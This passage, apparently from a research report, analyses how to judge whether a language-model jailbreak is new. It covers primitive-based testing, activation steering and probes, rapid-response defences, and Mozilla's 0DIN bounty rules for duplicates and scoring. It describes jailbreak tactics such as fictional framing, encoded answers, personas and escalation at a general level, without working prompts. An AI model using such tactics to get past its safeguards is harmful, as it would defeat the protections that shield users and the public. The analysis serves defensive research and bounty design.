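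FAR.AI's design lets it estimate what each primitive contributes. In the random pool, the choice of one primitive was largely independent of the others, so FAR.AI could compare the success rates of variants with and without a given primitive. It calls the difference the primitive's marginal lift. Marginal lift is better evidence of what a primitive contributes than a label someone assigned after reading a prompt.

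However, an average can hide how primitives work together. In Wei and colleagues' encoding tests on GPT-4, asking for an encoded answer raised the success rate by 3 points when the question was plain and by 25 points when the question was encoded too. FAR.AI's measure would average these to a lift of 14 points, which doesn't show that this primitive has almost no effect alone.

### What the test could have missed

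FAR.AI tested only static attacks, in which every message, including any follow-up, is written before the attack begins. It left out dynamic attacks, which repeatedly query a model and use the results to improve the prompt, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. FAR.AI acknowledges that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show only how those models performed against static attacks.

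A ranking based on static attacks may not hold when attackers adapt. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 earlier models with single prompts and longer conversations. Anthropic's models resisted single prompts best, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but adaptive attackers succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8%. Cisco used different requests and a different measure of success, so its percentages can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's.

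There is also a longer record of experts breaking well-protected models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested, although jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later and may be harder to break.

Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks may come largely from a filter outside the model. In FAR.AI's tests without jailbreaks, Anthropic's system blocked every harmful request before the model generated any text. Such a filter could stop many unrelated tactics by recognising the subject of the request, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how the model itself responds to each tactic. FAR.AI did not measure how many harmless questions on the same subjects the filter also blocks.

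The expert results depend on one person's experience, so the value of expertise cannot be separated from that person's habits. Another red-teamer might have favoured other primitives and found different weak points, or confirmed that the same few primitives matter most.

FAR.AI's automated scoring also missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks in the sample of 600 answers that experts had labelled, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If the errors were spread evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% and meet the bar.

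The scoring did worst in biology, where it missed a third of true jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would appear to work only 67% of the time and would not count as universal. Scoring errors may be part of the reason FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models. They can't fully explain the result, because ten expert variants did count as universal in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. The filters also blocked more plain requests in biology than in any other domain. The miss rate for strong jailbreaks may also be lower than 23.6%, since most of the sample was chosen to balance apparent successes and failures.

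Some of these difficulties come from counting jailbreaks at all. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For help with chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer than the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. This rate doesn't rise just because testers run more variants, but it still depends on the mix of attacks. For example, adding a thousand near-copies of a jailbreak that the model already resists would lower the rate and make the model look safer.

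## Is an unseen jailbreak new? Evidence from skills, defences and model internals

FAR.AI knew the components of the jailbreaks it assembled, but a jailbreak from outside comes with no list of components, and even completely unfamiliar wording may hide an old idea. To look beyond the wording, researchers have tried to describe new attacks as combinations of old skills, checked whether a defence against one attack also stops another, and compared how different attacks affect a model's activations.

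### New attacks as combinations of old skills

The recombination claim is that most new jailbreaks only combine skills used in earlier ones. A skill here is much the same as a tactic, or what FAR.AI calls a primitive. If the claim is true, a developer could prepare for future attacks by training a model on the known skills, and few reports would count as new.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionary learning to help defences generalise to unseen jailbreaks. In dictionary learning, a program looks for a set of basic elements such that a combination of a few of them comes close to each item in a dataset:

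$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers representing one attack, the $d$ terms are the elements of the dictionary, and most of the $z$ terms are zero. One could test the recombination claim by building the dictionary only from attacks published before a certain date and measuring how closely it reproduces later ones.

A close match is weak evidence if the dictionary is large. If each attack is a list of 100 numbers, any 100 independent elements can reproduce every possible attack exactly, including ones nobody has invented. Limiting the number of elements per attack only partly solves this. FAR.AI's 67 primitives form more than nine million sets of five, so it would be surprising if a new attack resembled none of them.

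A good test therefore needs a comparison. One option is to apply the same dictionary to harmless prompts. If it describes those just as well, its success with later jailbreaks is weak evidence of recombination. Another is to build a second dictionary of the same size from earlier and later attacks together. If the second describes the later attacks much better, they contain something the earlier ones lacked.

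Another difficulty with written skill descriptions is that someone has to decide which skills a new attack uses. A language model given a list of old skills may describe a new attack in old terms, much as GPT-4 reused the wording of WildTeaming's seed list. Having people label attacks without knowing the list or the publication dates would be a useful but expensive check.

The dictionary also has to be free of duplicates, which brings back the problem of telling tactics apart. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* that written descriptions of skills often overlap in ways that are hard to resolve. They cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, whose first author also worked on their paper, for the separate deduplication this requires. They propose looking for skills in the model's activations instead, which doesn't require anyone to describe the attack in words.

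### Looking for skills in activations

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Kang and colleagues collect activations for many texts and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. They treat these directions as the model's own skills, and argue that the skills cannot be redundant because the directions are all at right angles to each other. This rules out geometric duplicates, but two directions could still both reflect what a person would call one tactic.

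The directions also depend on the model. On the same collection of mathematical solutions, the strongest direction separated symbolic calculus from conceptual reasoning about discrete objects in a Llama model, and from combinatorial proofs about strategies in a Qwen model. If jailbreaks behave similarly, two companies that apply the same method to the same attacks on their own models will find different skills.

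For jailbreaks, Kang and colleagues collected 1,494 prompts from 32 papers covering two years of research. They ran the prompts through Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model with weak safety training, and recorded the activations of one middle layer at the end of each prompt. They plotted these activations along their two strongest directions. Prompts from different attack families overlapped substantially, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that attacks with different wording share underlying behaviours.

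The plot is only suggestive, because two prompts that coincide in its two directions may be far apart in others. Even the strongest 25 directions, which Kang and colleagues used for their next experiment, retain only 73% of the variation. The activations reflect the harmful request as well as the tactic, so two prompts may be close because they ask for similar things. Kang and colleagues measured the activations at the end of the prompt because the decision to comply or refuse is largely concentrated there, so two unrelated attacks could look alike just because both make the model ready to comply. Kang and colleagues also pooled all the papers, so the overlap does not show that later attacks borrowed from earlier ones.

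In the next experiment, they used the activations to choose training examples that differ as much as possible. Starting from one prompt, a program repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from everything it has already chosen. If $S_t$ is the set of prompts chosen so far and $z_i$ is the position of prompt $i$ in the 25 directions, the next choice is

$$i_{t+1} = \arg\max_{i \notin S_t} \; \min_{j \in S_t} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

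The part after "arg max" is the distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. A company could use this distance as a novelty score for incoming reports, with its archive as $S_t$, but it would have to choose a threshold, much as WildTeaming did.

Kang and colleagues trained the Mistral model on 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts and a fixed set of harmless instructions, and compared this selection of jailbreak prompts with a random one. They then counted explicit refusals on two tests of 2,000 prompts each, one from WildJailbreak and the other using prompts that *Adversarial Déjà Vu* composed from skills.

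| Jailbreak prompts in training | WildJailbreak: selected | WildJailbreak: random | Composed skills: selected | Composed skills: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The selected prompts did better in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 37 refusals in 2,000 (1.9 percentage points). On WildJailbreak, 70 selected prompts did as well as 80 random ones, and 80 did as well as 90. On the composed skills, the advantage was equivalent to at most about three extra prompts. The consistent advantage is weaker evidence than it appears, because each larger selection contains the smaller ones and the results include no range for different random draws.

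The random baseline is a more serious problem. Kang and colleagues present the result as evidence that covering activations works better than covering written categories. To test that, they would have needed a third selection, with prompts spread evenly over the categories of a taxonomy. Such a selection would also avoid many duplicates and might have done as well as theirs. The score also counts refusals of attacks, so a model could score higher by becoming more reluctant to answer anything.

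### Whether one defence stops both

A developer may care less about shared skills than about whether an existing defence will stop a new attack. Two jailbreaks could therefore count as the same tactic if a defence fitted to one also stops the other. This criterion resembles the one-fix rule for software bugs, but it replaces the fix with a defence whose effect a researcher can measure.

An experiment by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) in *Rapid Response* shows how the criterion would work, though they did not propose it. They tested whether a company could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They took six attack strategies and created an unseen variant of each.

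| Strategy | What the unseen variant changes |
|---|---|
| PAIR, automated rewriting | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM, a request nested in another task | Uses a different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key, a warning in place of a refusal | Also dictates the opening of the answer |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo, gradual escalation | Also encodes the user's messages |
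| Cipher, an encoded request | Uses a different code |

For each strategy, a language model received a successful example, summarised the strategy and wrote imitations with other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy and used the results, along with harmless prompts from WildChat, to fit five defences:

- regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of text
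- a classifier on the prompt's embedding
- an input guard that receives the five most similar known attacks as examples
- an input guard fine-tuned on the attacks
- a defensive text added to the end of each prompt

The defences were tested on GPT-4o and two small open models. The test requests differed from those in the training examples, so a defence could not succeed by memorising the examples.

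The fine-tuned guard did best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. The models and guards are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a defence can generalise far beyond the exact prompt reported.

Regular expressions cut the success of the original strategies more than fifteenfold after one example of each, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the fine-tuned guard did. The embedding classifier had the same weakness. The added text sometimes worked better on the variants than on the originals. A company that used regular expressions might therefore treat a variant as a new tactic, while one with a fine-tuned guard would treat it as a duplicate.

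The fine-tuned guard's average attack success rate over the original and unseen attacks together also depended on the amount of proliferation, falling from 12% with no imitations to about 1.3% with the maximum number. How many future reports one report covers therefore depends on how much computing the company uses to imitate the attack, and also on how the language model summarises the strategy. If the model's summary presents the data format as the essential part of an attack, the imitations will keep that format and may do little to help the guard block other versions.

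Some of the six variants also differ from their originals much more than others. In FAR.AI's scheme, using more examples in a many-shot attack would presumably be a new setting of the same jailbreak, whereas encoding an escalating conversation adds a second primitive. The averages combine these cases, so a high average does not mean that a particular addition makes no difference.

A defence that blocks everything would make all jailbreaks count as one tactic. Peng and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting the fine-tuned guard's threshold so that it refused about as many WildChat prompts as before. But a guard could also succeed by learning to distinguish the harmful requests in their attack set from ordinary chat, without learning much about tactics. Peng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning adapted the guard to WildChat. A stricter test would include harmless prompts that use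 the same tactics as the attacks, like those in WildJailbreak.

The choice of defence can change how many tactics the three story-based reports represent. An input guard trained on imitations of report A might also stop B and C, since all three use stories. An output filter that checks for the forbidden information would stop A and B but might miss C, whose answer is encoded. The three reports would then count as one tactic under the input guard but two under the output filter. A further report, D, could use an encoded answer without a story, which the input guard might miss and the output filter would treat like C.

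### Steering one jailbreak with another

Applying this criterion to individual pairs requires fitting a separate defence to each jailbreak and testing it on all the others. Peng and colleagues gave each defence examples of every strategy at once, so we cannot tell from their results which example helped against which attack. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested individual pairs using a defence that changes a model's activations.

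They assembled 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and tested them on four open models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each effective type $j$, they compared the activations at the end of a prompt with and without the jailbreak. The average difference is that type's jailbreak vector:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \left(a_{\text{jailbreak}} - a_{\text{plain}}\right)$$

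Here $D$ is a set of requests, and each difference is between two activations for the same request. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the model writes its answer should undo some of the jailbreak's effect. Ball and colleagues tried each vector on 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, so the starting success rate was 100%.

The vectors also worked well against other types of jailbreak. The one from a jailbreak that imposes arbitrary style rules left an average success rate below 1% on every model. In the main comparison, no vector left a success rate above 14%. Random vectors of the same length left rates between 57% and 71%, partly because they sometimes damaged the answers so badly that the answers no longer addressed the question. The vector from GCG's near-gibberish also stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

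But transfer between two types was not always equally strong in both directions. On MPT 7B, the vector from a request for an encyclopedia article left 11 of the 20 style-rule jailbreaks working, whereas the style-rule vector left only 2 of the 20 encyclopedia jailbreaks working. On Vicuna 13B, a version of the encyclopedia jailbreak and a role-play attack were similarly uneven, with 7 jailbreaks still working in one direction and none in the other. These pairs are among the most lopsided in a large set of comparisons, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, a rule based on transfer needs to specify the direction. A company could require the defence against the old jailbreak to stop the new one, or require each jailbreak's defence to stop the other, and the two rules would sometimes lead to different decisions.

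Transfer doesn't always sort jailbreaks into neat groups either. On Vicuna 13B, the encyclopedia vector stopped all 20 jailbreaks based on invented examples, and the vector from those jailbreaks stopped all 20 role-play jailbreaks. But the encyclopedia vector left 7 of the role-play jailbreaks working. Matching by transfer, like matching by similarity threshold, is therefore not transitive.

### How much the jailbreaks share

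Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks they studied share a common component. They note that the vectors work across types, including types that Wei and colleagues had assigned to different causes. The vectors also point in fairly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. They can cause jailbreaks as well as prevent them. When vectors were added to plain harmful requests, between 27% and 93% of the requests succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% with a random vector.

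The similarity between the vectors is less impressive than it seems, because each one involves subtracting the activations of plain harmful requests. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average activations for two types of jailbreak and $b$ the average for the plain requests, all measured from a common centre. Suppose that the three have the same length $L$ and are at right angles, so that the two jailbreaks have nothing in common. The cosine similarity of their vectors is then

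$$\frac{(m_1-b)\cdot(m_2-b)}{\lVert m_1-b\rVert\,\lVert m_2-b\rVert} = \frac{L^2}{\sqrt{2}L \cdot \sqrt{2}L} = 0.5$$

Real activations will not fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows that the shared baseline alone can produce similarities in the range Ball and colleagues found.

The steering results are stronger evidence because they concern behaviour, but they too could have a broad explanation. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model would normally refuse. A vector might therefore restore refusals even if little in it is specific to successful jailbreaks.

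A less prominent result supports this explanation. Translating a request into Italian jailbroke Qwen only 0.85% of the time, yet when the vector from this translation was applied, an average of about 4% of the other types' successful jailbreaks still worked on that model. The vector was much less effective on Vicuna 13B, where about 36% still worked, so the explanation is probably incomplete. But at least for Qwen, one jailbreak's vector stopping another jailbreak is poor evidence that the two use the same tactic.

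To investigate what the common component might be, Ball and colleagues constructed a direction that distinguishes harmful questions from similar harmless ones and measured how strongly it appeared at the end of each prompt. Most of the effective jailbreaks weakened it, which may mean they made the request seem less harmful to the model. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most were not the most successful. On Qwen, a role-play attack succeeded 97% of the time although the direction remained relatively strong. The weakening was also less pronounced overall on MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues accept that making a request seem less harmful may be only one of several mechanisms.

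### Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models. An automatic grader labelled each attempt as a success or failure. They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict these labels from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. A second grader broadly agreed with the first on which attacks worked best (a Spearman correlation of 0.82).

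They used a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and two kinds of non-linear probe, which can also respond to combinations of activations. When the training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would be 50% accurate, because half the attempts in these data had succeeded.

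Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned something common to all jailbreaks. They took the ten most successful attacks for each model and held each one out of training in turn. If success always depended on the same features, a probe trained on nine attacks should also work on the tenth.

| Probe | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
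| Linear | 47% | 62% | 64% | 79% | 41% |
| Transformer (non-linear) | 61% | 56% | 62% | 76% | 48% |
| Multilayer perceptron (non-linear) | 52% | 55% | 55% | 74% | 51% |

Accuracy was mostly much lower and varied greatly between held-out attacks. The averages seem to include one test with nothing held out, so the true figures may be slightly different. Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features and that no simple feature works for all of them. They do not rule out a universal feature that their probes could not find.

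However, low accuracy on a new attack can also come from a badly set threshold, even when the probe has found the right feature. The held-out tests seem to include all 300 requests for each attack. Suppose a new attack succeeds on 60 of them, and a probe ranks these 60 above all the others but predicts success for the top 210. Its ranking is perfect, but it makes 150 mistakes and is only 50% accurate. Conversely, a probe that always predicts success would have high accuracy on an attack that nearly always works. A measure of ranking would separate these possibilities better than accuracy does.

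On held-out attacks, the linear probe was the most accurate of the three on both Llama models and on Ministral, so these results do not favour non-linear features either. The evidence for non-linear features comes from a different experiment, in which Kirch and colleagues used the probes to change the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests. Without intervention, the models complied with 21% of the requests on average. The best non-linear probe could raise this to 41% or lower it to 4.8%, compared with 28% and 15% for the linear probe. This is good evidence that the non-linear probe had found features that influence compliance. But the test used no jailbreaks, so it does not show whether a change fitted to one attack would stop another.

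### Why the two studies disagree

Kirch and colleagues say their findings challenge the assumption of universal jailbreak features, which they attribute to Ball and colleagues, among others. The two studies used different models, which could explain part of the disagreement. Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred best on Ministral, which they say lacks explicit safety training. Weakly protected models may have only a simple tendency to refuse, which many jailbreaks can overcome in the same way. That would also fit the overlap Kang and colleagues found in another weakly protected Mistral model.

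But the measurements probably matter as well as the choice of model, because the Qwen family gave nearly opposite results in the two studies. Ball and colleagues found the strongest transfer on Qwen1.5 14B, where most vectors stopped every jailbreak they were tried on. Kirch and colleagues found some of the worst transfer on Qwen2.5 7B, where the probes were no better than guessing. The two models do differ in version and size, though, and later safety training may have changed how refusals work.

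Both sets of results could be right, because Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed ones. Suppose every jailbreak makes a request look less like a plain harmful question, and whether it then succeeds depends on details of the attack. Undoing the shared change would stop all of the jailbreaks, as Ball and colleagues found, but a probe could not use that change to predict success, because failed attempts would show it too.

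The choice of comparison also helps explain why Kang and colleagues saw attack families overlap while Ball and colleagues, who also used PCA, saw clear clusters. Ball and colleagues first subtracted the activations of the plain request, which removes much of the variation due to the request's subject. They also grouped prompts by specific jailbreak type, and each type mostly used a fixed form, whereas Kang and colleagues compared attack families from 32 papers. A company using such a plot to identify duplicates could get a different answer from the same prompts if it skipped the subtraction.

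Running both experiments on the same models and attacks would help answer this. Researchers could fit a vector to each attack, test it on all the others, and check whether the probes fail on the same pairs that show poor transfer. If they do, that would be evidence that the tactics really differ, though the experiment would cover only the model itself and not the filters around it.

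## 0DIN: how a jailbreak bounty handles duplicates

Unlike researchers who compare activations, a bounty programme has to decide whether two jailbreaks use the same tactic, because the answer determines whom it pays and how much. 0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, is Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. It pays outside researchers who find security weaknesses in widely used models and applications from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It launched in June 2024, according to *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026).

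0DIN accepts several kinds of bug, including ways to run unauthorised code through an AI application. Jailbreaks earn some of the lower rewards. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, compared with $15,000 for extracting a model's weights.

### From abstract to publication

0DIN recommends that a researcher start with an abstract, which is a high-level description of the finding with a list of the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN tells the researcher whether the finding is in scope and roughly what it might pay. The researcher can then decide whether to send the full details. In its terms, 0DIN doesn't promise to mention earlier reports of the same bug in this reply, so a researcher could write up a finding in full before learning that it is a duplicate.

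0DIN tries to validate the full report within two weeks, and the researcher must keep the details confidential during that time. If 0DIN and the researcher agree on a contract, the researcher must stay silent until 0DIN publishes the bug. 0DIN commits to paying within 30 days of the agreement. It also contacts the model's developer, who can choose to receive the full report.

0DIN has different publication rules for bugs in applications and bugs in models. If 0DIN can reach the maker of an application, the maker has up to 120 days to fix the bug. The terms set no deadline for bugs in models, which include jailbreaks. 0DIN publishes these once it decides, at its sole discretion, that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. That could take a long time, since retraining a model may weaken a jailbreak without stopping it completely.

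### Three reports for $850 or $1,500

0DIN's terms, updated on 2 October 2026, require a bug to be original, unreported and non-public, and to affect the latest generation of a model. Someone who reports a bug 0DIN already knows about can still receive part of the bounty.

For a low-severity bug, the first report gets 100% of the bounty, the second 50% and the third 20%. Later reporters share the credit but get no money. This scale applies only if nobody had already told the vendor or the public about the bug. For a bug of medium severity or higher, the first report and any duplicates that arrive within seven days split a single bounty. The terms list no payment for a medium-severity duplicate that arrives on the eighth day, so its author presumably gets nothing.

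Suppose the three story-based reports from earlier arrive in the order A, B, C, and each would earn $500 on its own as a low-severity bug. A and B use different stories, and C uses A's story but asks for an encoded answer.

| 0DIN's decision | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are one tactic | $500 | $250 | $100 | $850 |
| A and B are one tactic, C is another | $500 | $250 | $500 | $1,250 |
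| They are three tactics | $500 | $500 | $500 | $1,500 |

Whether the reports count as duplicates changes 0DIN's total payout by at most $650, but whoever sent C gets five times as much if C counts as new. The difference in total payout grows with more reports. 0DIN never pays more than $850 in total for a low-severity bug, so a fourth report costs it nothing if it is a duplicate and $500 if it isn't. If the three reports were instead of medium severity, worth $1,000 each and all sent within a week, 0DIN would pay $1,000 if they counted as one tactic and $3,000 if they counted as three.

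Under the terms, if duplicates of medium severity or higher differ in quality, the researchers split the bounty that the weaker report deserves, and whoever wrote the better one also gets a "prorated additional bounty". For example, if one report deserves $1,000 and the other $600, each researcher gets $300 before the additional bounty. The terms don't include a formula for the additional amount.

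They also give no test for when two reports match, although they set out what happens to duplicates. "Duplicate" could refer to any of the five levels of sameness described earlier, from exact text to underlying cause. Almost every report would earn a full bounty if duplicates had to match word for word, and almost none would if they only had to share an underlying cause. 0DIN's staff must be using some rule in between, perhaps an informal one, and all bounties are at their discretion. Software companies can at least ask whether one fix would close both bugs, but that test doesn't work for a trained model.

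0DIN has financial reasons to merge too many reports or too few. Merging reports saves money on bounties. But according to its *About Us* page, 0DIN also turns researchers' findings into products, and more separate reports may make those products more attractive. There is no evidence that either consideration affects its decisions. Still, a researcher who disputes a duplicate decision has no published rule to cite.

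It is also unclear what happens when one person submits several variants. The low-severity rule refers to the first, second and third submissions but doesn't require them to come from different people. Read literally, it would pay one researcher $850 for three variants of the same tactic. 0DIN could refuse to pay, but the question is likely to come up because some contributors are prolific; 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* credits one person with 157 submissions.

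### Labels from a study of attackers

0DIN publishes a vocabulary for describing jailbreaks, the *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, which has three levels: category, strategy and technique. For example, the category Possible Worlds covers imagined settings with different rules. World Building is a strategy within that category, and Scenarios is one technique for carrying it out. A report can have several of these three-part labels.

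0DIN based the taxonomy on *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), a study of the people who attack language models, their motives and their methods. The study is a "grounded theory", meaning the researchers developed their categories from the material they collected instead of starting with a hypothesis, so the taxonomy largely reflects how attackers describe their own work. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* uses "strategy" in much the same way, to mean the mental model behind an attack.

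This is a sensible way to describe what people do, but it can separate attacks that work for the same reason. One researcher may see a prompt as role-play, while another sees a similar prompt as an appeal to authority. Conversely, two researchers may both say they built a fictional scenario, although one relied on the fiction and the other on the document format the scenario called for.

Some of the labels also overlap. 0DIN puts the technique Personas in the category Fictionalizing and Perspective Shifting in the category Stratagems, but its descriptions of both include asking the model to respond as an expert. A reviewer who searches under one label could therefore miss a copy filed under the other. 0DIN's description of the strategy Stylizing doesn't seem to fit its label. It describes a method of questioning that hints at groups of people, but Formal Language, a technique within Stylizing,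 only involves writing in an academic style.

The techniques vary in breadth too. The QuickStart guide defines a technique as the "exact method", but one of its examples is wrapping a request in a fictional scenario, which Sorokoletova and colleagues would call Fictional Framing. If two reports were duplicates whenever they shared a technique this broad, all story-based jailbreaks would count as one tactic.

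0DIN doesn't claim to use the labels for that purpose. 0DIN's *Taxonomies Tab* mentions using them to search the catalogue, produce charts and follow trends. These uses need much less precision than deciding on payment, because a few mislabelled reports will hardly change a chart.

### Three forensic titles

Even the titles of published reports show the difficulty. 0DIN lists jailbreaks called "Forensic Training Scenario", "Forensic Field Guide" and "Forensic Court Blueprint Persona". Going by the titles alone, these could be one tactic, since all three seem to present a forbidden request as forensic work. They could also be three, since training material, a field guide and a court document are different kinds of text, or two, if only the persona matters.

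The earlier schemes would give different answers. FAR.AI might treat the kind of document as a detail and the persona as an additional primitive, which would make the first two jailbreaks variants of each other and the third a different composite. WildTeaming would compare written descriptions, so its answer would depend on whether forensics, the document or the character came first in GPT-4's descriptions. A company's input guard trained on one of the three jailbreaks might stop them all.

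Titles are weak evidence because 0DIN asks researchers to write their own. The shared word "forensic" may mean that the reports exploit the same weakness, or only that several people chose the same word. A single report can also have two titles. The listed "Forensic Training Scenario" has its own page under the title *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Forensic Training Module Framing" Tactic*. Another jailbreak is listed as "Inverted Rules Chemistry Video" but appears on its own page as "Opposite-Legal Conditional Mode Flip". Anyone who counted titles would probably count that report twice, since the two names share no words.

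Two further reports with "forensic" in their titles, 0DIN's "Forensic Case Study Escalation" and "Forensic NIP Wrapper", share a taxonomy label with both the training report and 0DIN's "Forensic Court Blueprint Persona".

| Report | Techniques in its labels |
|---|---|
| Forensic Training Scenario | Scenarios |
| Forensic Court Blueprint Persona | Scenarios, Personas |
| Forensic Case Study Escalation | Scenarios, Personas, Claim Authority, Perspective Shifting |
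| Forensic NIP Wrapper | Scenarios, Claim Authority, Formal Language |

All four have the Scenarios label, but no two have the same set of labels. They count as one tactic if a single shared label is enough for a duplicate, and as four if the whole set has to match.

FAR.AI's overlap formula gives answers in between. If each label is treated as a primitive and the reports have equal weights, the four count as about 1.9 distinct jailbreaks. But FAR.AI removes any primitive that every candidate has. If these four were the whole pool, this would remove Scenarios and leave the training report with no labels. If that report is then treated as overlapping only with itself, the count rises to about 3.1. The labels are also much broader than FAR.AI's primitives, so neither number should be used to decide a payment.

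Each of the four reports has its own case number, so 0DIN keeps them as separate entries. The case numbers don't show whether 0DIN paid for each report as an original bug, because the terms don't specify whether a duplicate gets its own entry.

0DIN seems to judge originality at a finer level than its taxonomy. If the techniques in the table come from the 2023 study, none of them was new when 0DIN received the reports, so a rule requiring a technique outside the taxonomy would have excluded all four. 0DIN may be looking for new combinations of old techniques or new ways of carrying them out, but it is unclear from the terms whether a new combination counts as original.

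### A score for breadth and quality

0DIN has published a much more exact method for ranking jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each one a score from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

All four variables range from 0 to 1:

- $BV$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects.
- $BM$ is the share of tested models that it affects.
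- $RT$, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which it works. If the jailbreak can't be adapted to another subject, $RT$ is 0.
- $FD$, for fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden answers.

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. Its score is

$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 6.95$$

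Breadth accounts for 70% of the weight, divided among vendors, models and subjects, and answer quality accounts for the other 30%. 0DIN uses five standard tests to make the scores comparable, covering two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and a copyrighted novel. An answer must reach 70% to qualify for a bounty, or 80% for the novel. The jailbreak must also work on at least one model other than Grok and those from Mistral and Cohere, which 0DIN considers too permissive.

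No part of the formula compares a jailbreak with earlier ones. If someone submitted an exact copy of the jailbreak in the example, it would also score 6.95. A completely new tactic could do much worse. Suppose it affected one of five vendors and one of ten models, worked on only one subject and had the same average quality of 80%. Its score would be

$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 3.05$$

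0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* applied the score to Policy Puppetry, a jailbreak that the security company HiddenLayer had published a few weeks earlier. Policy Puppetry scored 7.06, and the paper called it "a substantial discovery" that would be eligible for a bounty. 0DIN presumably meant only that the score was high enough, since its current terms exclude public jailbreaks.

The score also depends on what 0DIN chooses to test. When it scored Policy Puppetry, it capped the number of models at 10, so a jailbreak that affected nine of the 15 tested models received 0.9 for $BM$. The cap is now 31, so a jailbreak that affected the same nine models would receive a lower value. An old score and a new one may therefore differ only because the cap changed.

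0DIN compares JEF with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to rank the severity of bugs. Software companies also have the CVE rules for counting bugs, but 0DIN has published no equivalent.

### The two-category rule

In March 2026, 0DIN began requiring a jailbreak to work in at least two of the categories of forbidden content that JEF tests, such as illegal drugs and copyrighted text, as Eddings explains. Before then, one category was enough to qualify, although breadth already counted toward the score. The rule applies only to jailbreaks. 0DIN uses other criteria for attacks on AI agents, which can use tools and take actions for a user.

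Eddings argues that a jailbreak that works in only one category is probably "a tuning artifact", a narrow gap left by a particular training decision, which the vendor can patch. On this view, a jailbreak that works in several categories exploits a structural weakness that affects more users and is harder to fix.

This fits the definition of a tactic as something separate from the request it is used for. A method that gets past guardrails only for questions about one drug may depend on that subject and be hardly reusable. Asking for a second category is a simple way to check, and it spares 0DIN's staff some reports of little value.

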